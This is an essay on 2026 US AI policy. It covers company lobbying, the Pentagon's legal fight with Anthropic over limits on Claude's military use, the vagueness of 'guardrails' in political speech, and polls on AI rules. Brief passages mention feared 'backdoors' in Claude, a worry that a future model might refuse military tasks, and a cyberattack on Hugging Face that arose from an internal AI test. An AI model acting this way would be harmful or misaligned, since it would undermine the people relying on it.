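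In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Stigler's theory of regulatory capture applies most simply when an industry is united, but here companies funded opposing sides. Their disagreement gives legislators some protection, since each side can expose the other's interests. But it leaves out everyone who cannot spend millions, and it does not help the public where the big developers agree, such as on overriding state laws.

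A company may favor a rule because its leaders believe in it, because it hurts rivals more, or because it is milder than the law they expect otherwise. Its support is therefore not proof that the rule serves the company, though critics of regulation sometimes treat it that way. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons. Bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut, but their profits did not prove the Baptists wrong about alcohol.

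A company can also gain from a rule that helps the public. In the earlier example of two rival developers, a law requiring both to run the safety test would leave both better off and everyone else safer, so either company would have good reason to lobby for it.

A better test for self-interest is whether a company that supports a rule in general removes the independent auditor, the penalty or the right to inspect. Those changes are stronger evidence than its public statements. Anthropic's draft does worse on this test than the company's general support for regulation would suggest. The same test applies to Google's plan for an industry-funded regulator, with its limits on what auditors may see.

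### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the government punished a company for insisting on limits to how the government could use its AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

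Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute later made this argument more fully, saying that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but those who decide how to wage war should be accountable to the American people.

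On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, the department would exclude it as a national security risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because that act is for companies whose products the country needs. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March the department formally named Anthropic a "supply chain risk", under powers that Congress created to protect government systems from sabotage and similar threats.

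Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond the law it relied on. That law allows the department to keep a supplier out of sensitive systems, but not to make contractors boycott the supplier. The whole written justification was a four-page memo that warned of hidden "backdoors" in Claude. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it cannot reach or alter a model after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On March 4, the day after the formal decision, the official who had written the memo emailed Amodei about the contract and said they were "very close".

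On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result, by a 2–1 vote, about a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a 2018 law on procurement security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it would not perform military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the company's free speech and fair procedure claims. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its restrictions does not pose the sort of danger the law covers (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

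The majority worries about changes Anthropic might make to future versions of Claude, since it cannot change the ones already installed. A military that relies on a supplier has reason to care whether the next product will do what it needs. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and the written record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss such a change. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That description fits every large AI model, so it cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

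Both rulings remain in force because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but Lin's ruling against the wider boycott stands. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

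Even Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may buy AI from whomever it likes. Refusing to renew a contract over its terms would have been an ordinary commercial decision. The government misused its power by trying to cut Anthropic off from customers who had nothing to do with the military. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) warned the appeals court that using national security as a pretext in contract disputes would threaten other suppliers too. Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting it, in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

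Thayer still has a point about who should set such limits. Nobody elected Anthropic, and its restrictions would disappear if its leaders changed their minds or the Pentagon chose another supplier. Congress could settle the question by writing its own limits on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. Those limits would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and no chief executive or defense secretary could remove them alone.

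### Protection against misuse

Opponents of regulation can draw a strong lesson from this dispute. If developers needed a federal licence, an official could have hinted that approval would come more easily to a company that accepted "all lawful uses", and there might be no written order for a court to review. Supporters can answer that, without any AI licensing law, the government used its procurement powers to punish Anthropic and later used its export powers to restrict Fable 5. Rejecting new AI laws would leave those powers intact, while a careful statute could narrow them.

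| Protection | How it worked in the Pentagon dispute | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The law behind Lin's case required a written finding that milder measures would not work; officials asserted this but recorded none that they had considered | One legal route for restricting a model, so that officials cannot switch to another law with weaker limits |
| Courts | Lin ruled six months after the ban began; the appeals court refused to suspend the parallel designation while it considered the case | A hearing within days, and an order that lapses unless a judge extends it |
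| Published criteria | The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar models, but excluded only Anthropic | The same written test for every developer, with reasons for each decision |
| Divided authority | The Pentagon was the unhappy customer and also decided whether its supplier was a threat | Separate bodies to buy, test and restrict models |

Of these protections, only the courts clearly restrained the government, and they did so slowly and incompletely. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it described Anthropic's risk as "relatively contained" financial harm to one company. Anthropic had presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It could survive those losses and pay for two lawsuits, but a smaller developer might have given in before any judge ruled.

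Published criteria would help most at an earlier stage, because a company could show at once that officials were treating it differently from its rivals. Dividing authority also helps, but only to a limited extent when every official involved answers to the same president. Congress could add an outside check by requiring officials to send it the evidence for any restriction, since Hegseth did not mention in his letters to its committees what milder measures he had considered.

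The risk also depends on how much discretion a rule gives officials. If a rule requires companies to report break-ins within 72 hours, officials have little to bargain with, because a company either sent the report or did not. They have much more to bargain with if they can refuse any model they consider unsafe. Congress can reduce that discretion by limiting the power to named dangers and agreed tests, though reliable tests exist for only some of those dangers.

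## How the debate decides what counts as a guardrail

A law can limit officials' discretion only if it specifies what they may do, and the word "guardrail" is very vague. Since 2023, American politicians and commentators have used it for conflicting policies.

### One word for opposed policies

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, used "guardrails" to mean something that only a government could provide. In a June 2023 speech, he argued that a company might not add guardrails voluntarily, especially if the law didn't require its rivals to add them, which is the race problem from the example of two rival developers. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, after the Senate's first AI Insight Forum that September, he said that "only government can be there to put in guardrails". He wanted them to deal with bias, jobs, worker education and "doomsday scenarios", but did not specify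 a type of rule.

On December 5, 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office promised "meaningful guardrails" in *Warren, Schmitt Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Encourage Resiliency, Competition in DoD Procurement*. The bill was meant to stop the largest technology companies from shutting out competitors when the Pentagon buys AI and cloud computing, and had little to do with dangerous models. Earlier that year, in *Keynote Speech*, Warren (2024) had called for breaking up those companies and accused them of avoiding accountability by claiming that AI is too complex to regulate. The companies have a motive to exaggerate the difficulty, but the staffing figures for American regulators suggest that the claim is partly true.

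Marar (2026) uses "guardrails" to defend light federal rules in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, a March 30 essay. He supports the Trump administration's plan to pre-empt state AI laws and rely on existing legal doctrines and the courts. He would add a federal privacy law that overrides state privacy laws, tax deductions for training workers and building data centers, and restraint in antitrust cases. Most of these proposals would limit state governments or help companies. Outside the title, the essay uses "guardrails" only once, to warn that they could end up constraining American competitiveness.

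Two months later, Juan Londono of the Cato Institute also promised "meaningful guardrails" in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He meant voluntary NIST guidelines and voluntary CAISI testing, which he preferred to licences.

In a post on September 14, 2026, quoted by Roll Call, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Here the guardrail is the president rather than a rule, which reverses the older political sense, in which guardrails restrain the president.

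On November 19, after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gave the phrase as "minimum guardrails". Neither phrase specified a type of rule. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific account, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That limit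 would apply to the two countries' armed forces and would not restrict AI companies' civilian work.

### Agreement that does not reach a bill

At the September 2023 forum, Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone in the room raised a hand. More than three years later, Congress still has not passed a general AI law. Those who raised their hands were probably sincere, but "a role" could mean a licensing agency or a federal law that cancels state rules, and supporters of one often oppose the other.

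A vague term like "guardrails" can help at the start of a negotiation. Newsweek reported that Representatives George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran launched a House caucus on AI safety in December 2026, and that Whitesides said it would advance "commonsense guardrails". The three, two Democrats and a Republican, can begin work under that label without first agreeing on whether to override state laws. The vagueness becomes harmful later if legislators get credit for supporting guardrails without having to vote for any.

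A politician can oppose one guardrail and ask for another without contradiction. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have created a state board to regulate frontier models, and asked researchers to help the state develop "responsible guardrails". The next year he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure and creates no such board. Newsom's position is easy to understand when the specific rules are named, but a voter who heard only that he supported guardrails could not have predicted either decision.

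### The middle between doing nothing and a ban

Supporters often present guardrails as compatible with fast progress. Whitesides said people in Washington too often describe the options as doing nothing or banning AI, and called this "a false choice". Third Way, a center-left think tank, recommends "meaningful guardrails" because it found that voters would give up some speed for safety but were not ready to freeze innovation. The AI Policy Institute, which conducts polls and favors AI regulation, told TIME in 2024 that people overwhelmingly want "that third path, mitigated AI development with guardrails".

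Whether a policy looks moderate depends on the extremes it is compared with. Almost any policy, including a strict licence, looks moderate between no rules and a ban on all AI, but a licence looks extreme if the options run only from voluntary testing to a federal licence. Marar's contrast between guardrails and "roadblocks" moves the middle further toward light rules. He says state AI laws constrain development, although California's SB 53, for example, does not let officials stop a release.

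This framing makes pauses and bans look unreasonable before anyone has examined them. But a ban can be narrow, like the EU's ban on nudification apps, and a pause can be short. OpenAI paused some of its own training twice in 2026 and kept developing AI afterwards. The case against a long, general pause is much stronger, but it should rest on evidence about pauses.

Some supporters of a pause also use the word "guardrails", meaning the condition for ending it. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed halting advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, which Common Dreams described as a pause "until guardrails are set up". Dario Amodei, who says he will campaign for strong guardrails, has said he would be open to a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, though he thinks that unlikely.

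### Substitutes for a public rule

If any limit counts as a guardrail, a company can meet a demand for guardrails by adding a filter, and a president can meet it with a private agreement. In a September 29 pact, AI executives agreed to voluntary measures "in lieu of new federal rules", according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. The White House's unpublished testing scheme would also count, even though the public cannot tell what it requires.

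Such measures may prevent harm, but whoever sets them can drop them. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said he was glad that the administration was already doing some testing informally, but wanted "to put a little more process around it" so that people could be sure it would continue. His bill with Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to set up a testing program for advanced AI, covering dangers such as loss of control. Government scientists might run much the same tests without the bill, but the bill would prevent officials from simply dropping them.

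### The objection that the word presumes danger

People who doubt that AI is especially dangerous object to the word "guardrail". In a 2025 essay on a draft of the report that Newsom had commissioned, the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, criticized the "presumption" that advanced AI models are dangerous and need guardrails. It argued that most of the harms in the draft, such as malware, cloned voices and biased decisions, had existed for years without frontier models. It wanted rules for particular uses, such as flight control software, instead of rules for models in general. It also doubted that regulators can look more than three or four years ahead, since nobody in 1975 could have written rules to secure an internet that did not yet exist. It did praise the draft for addressing "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what older technology already allows.

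The objection to the word "guardrails" is partly right. Highway engineers identify a hazard before they install a barrier, and a politician who calls for guardrails without naming a hazard has skipped that step. Asking about marginal risk would have improved the Fable 5 decision, because officials would have had to compare the model with weaker ones.

But the essay's evidence is now out of date. It found no sign that frontier models had been "a game-changer" in cyberattacks. The attack on Hugging Face and UK AISI's December test results are strong evidence that they now are. A rule for particular uses would probably not have covered that attack, since it came from an internal test. Rules on containing agents don't depend on predictions decades ahead, because the danger has already appeared. Governments can also reasonably require precautions against harms that are only possible, as they do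 with smoke alarms, if the burden is small enough.

### What the pollsters asked

Politicians and journalists are most likely to cite a figure from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found that 91 percent of Americans think it important that the United States "establish guardrails for AI systems". Newsweek later reported that 91 percent think the country should establish "safety guardrails", a close paraphrase that adds the word "safety" and omits that respondents rated how important guardrails were.

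Other surveys from the same year covered speed, trust and specific rules. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey center. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) covered individual rules. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reported a Fox News poll on who should be responsible. The AI Policy Institute had voters choose between pairs of policies for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

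| Pollster | Dates and sample | Subject, as the pollster reported it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27, 2026; 1,202 adults | Importance of the United States establishing "guardrails for AI systems" | Very important 74%; somewhat 17%; not so or not at all 7% |
| Quinnipiac | Same | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | Support 86%; oppose 9% |
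| Quinnipiac | Same | What AI companies should do about the pace of development | Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated 30%; slow down 47% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2026; 2,140 adults | The pace of AI development in the US | Too quick 64%; about right 25%; too slow 8% |
| AP-NORC | Same | Which party would do a better job handling AI | Democrats 23%; Republicans 21%; neither 39% |
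| Verasight | Published July 13, 2026; US adults | Federal authority to block an AI system found to pose a risk | Support 80% |
| Fox News | May 15–18, 2026; 1,002 registered voters | Who should have "a great deal of responsibility" for AI regulation | Technology industry 54%; federal government 51%; state governments 39% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | Standards 66%; ban 21% |

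Support for specific rules is nearly as high as support for "guardrails", so the word alone is unlikely to explain that support. Besides the 80 percent for a blocking power, Verasight found 89 percent support both for making companies disclose safety-test results and for independent review of the most powerful systems before release. The University of Maryland ran a harder test in summer 2025, giving people arguments on both sides before asking their views. A majority found it convincing that making companies disclose how they trained decision-making AI would be government overreach, but 74 percent still favored requiring them to disclose it to the government on request.

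People agree much less about who should be in charge. In an earlier poll, from December 2025, Fox News found that 28 percent of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 percent the states, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. In its May poll, voters could give several bodies a great deal of responsibility, and 51 percent gave it to the federal government. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the May question referred to the federal government as a whole instead of Congress. But a campaigner could still cite the May poll to argue that half of voters want federal regulation, or the December poll to argue that only a quarter do.

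Poll results also depend on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, but its "no regulation" option placed all responsibility on users, which few people would choose. A ban got 21 percent when the alternative was mandatory standards. Yet in a September Data for Progress poll of over 1,300 likely voters, more than two-thirds agreed with the proposal by Sanders and Casar, which combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence. The proposals differ, and the Hugging Face attack happened between the polls, but many people will also agree with a strict policy when they aren't offered a milder one.

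### Whether the word itself changes opinion

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that describes the same AI policy as "guardrails" to some people and as "regulation" to others, chosen at random. The closest studies vary something else:

- YouGov asked three groups about a six-month pause in April 2023. Support was 58 percent with no arguments, 61 percent with an argument in favor, and 60 percent with arguments on both sides.
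- Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages lowered support for regulation.
- *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to compare proposals that differed in purpose, in who wrote them and in whether they were national or international, but called all of them "regulation".

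Campaigners are testing their messages less formally. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that a story in favor of "safety guardrails" worked with both sides if it began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face attack and finally to catastrophe. The focus groups help a campaign decide what to say, but they can't separate the effect of the word "guardrails" from the effect of the story.

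A proper test would be cheap. Suppose support is 91 percent for "guardrails" and 86 percent for "regulation". To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a pollster needs in each group roughly:

7.84 × (0.91 × 0.09 + 0.86 × 0.14) / 0.05² ≈ 630 people

The total of about 1,260 is only slightly larger than Quinnipiac's sample, though the adjustments pollsters make to match the population would raise the total somewhat.

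### What 91 percent can tell a legislator

The Quinnipiac result is good evidence that few Americans want AI to have no limits. The margin of error, at most 3.5 points, is far too small to change that, and most of the 91 percent chose "very important". A member of Congress who votes for a moderate safety rule is unlikely to offend many voters.

The other answers in the same survey narrow down what people had in mind. Since 91 percent think guardrails important and 86 percent support mandatory independent standards, the two groups must overlap by at least:

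91 + 86 − 100 = 77 percent

So at least three-quarters of adults hold both views, and a voluntary pact on its own probably wouldn't satisfy them. By the same calculation, at least 68 percent both think guardrails are important and want companies to slow down or stop, which fits poorly with the idea that guardrails need not affect speed. But 69 percent agreed it is important to stay ahead of China, so at least 60 percent want both guardrails and an American lead. The published results do not show which of the two they would give up if they had to choose.

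The figure doesn't show whether legislators should require a licence or a report, how large a fine should be, or whether California should keep its own law. "The United States" could mean Congress, an agency or the president. Quinnipiac also finished its interviews two days before Trump announced the voluntary pact. A person can think a rule is important but vote mainly on the price of electricity.

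Polls are even less help in judging capacity, because they can measure whether people want officials to block dangerous models but not whether officials could identify one. Americans seem to have doubts about this themselves, since 39 percent told AP-NORC that neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI. A large majority can support rules even when distrust of the people who would write them is widespread, and together these views favor rules that leave officials little discretion.

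### Red tape, patchwork and other rival terms

Opponents and supporters of regulation have other terms that also build in a conclusion.

| Term | What it suggests | Policy it favors | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red tape | Rules waste time and achieve little | Repeal, or no new rules | The harm a rule prevents |
| Patchwork | The main problem is that state rules differ | Pre-emption | Whether a federal rule would replace the state ones |
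| Light touch | Strong rules would smother a new technology | Voluntary testing and existing law | What happens when a company refuses |
| Minimum standard | Every company owes the public at least this much | A federal rule that states may exceed | The cost of following different state rules above the minimum |

Calling a rule "red tape" implies that it is wasteful, just as calling it a "guardrail" implies that there is a danger to prevent. "Light touch" is more descriptive, and both sides use it. Londono defends a light touch, while Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes it and wants strong federal standards with independent testing.

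The word "standard" is the easiest to misunderstand, because a single national standard and a minimum standard can have opposite effects. Suppose Congress gave developers seven days to report a serious incident, as Moran's bill would. A minimum standard would let New York keep its 72-hour deadline, but a single standard that overrode state law would replace it with the slower federal one, even though Congress had passed a new safety rule.

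Poll results on pre-emption depend heavily on how the question describes it. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), a survey of 1,978 registered voters for a technology industry group, 69 percent said a "single, national standard" was important so that start-ups could compete with bigger companies. That wording mentions a benefit but not that state laws would lapse. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from a consumer group that opposes pre-emption, lists polls in which most people opposed a moratorium or ban on state AI laws. One federal law could both set a national standard and ban state AI laws, so the same voter could be in both majorities. A more useful question would be whether New York should be allowed to demand a report within 72 hours when federal law allows seven days.
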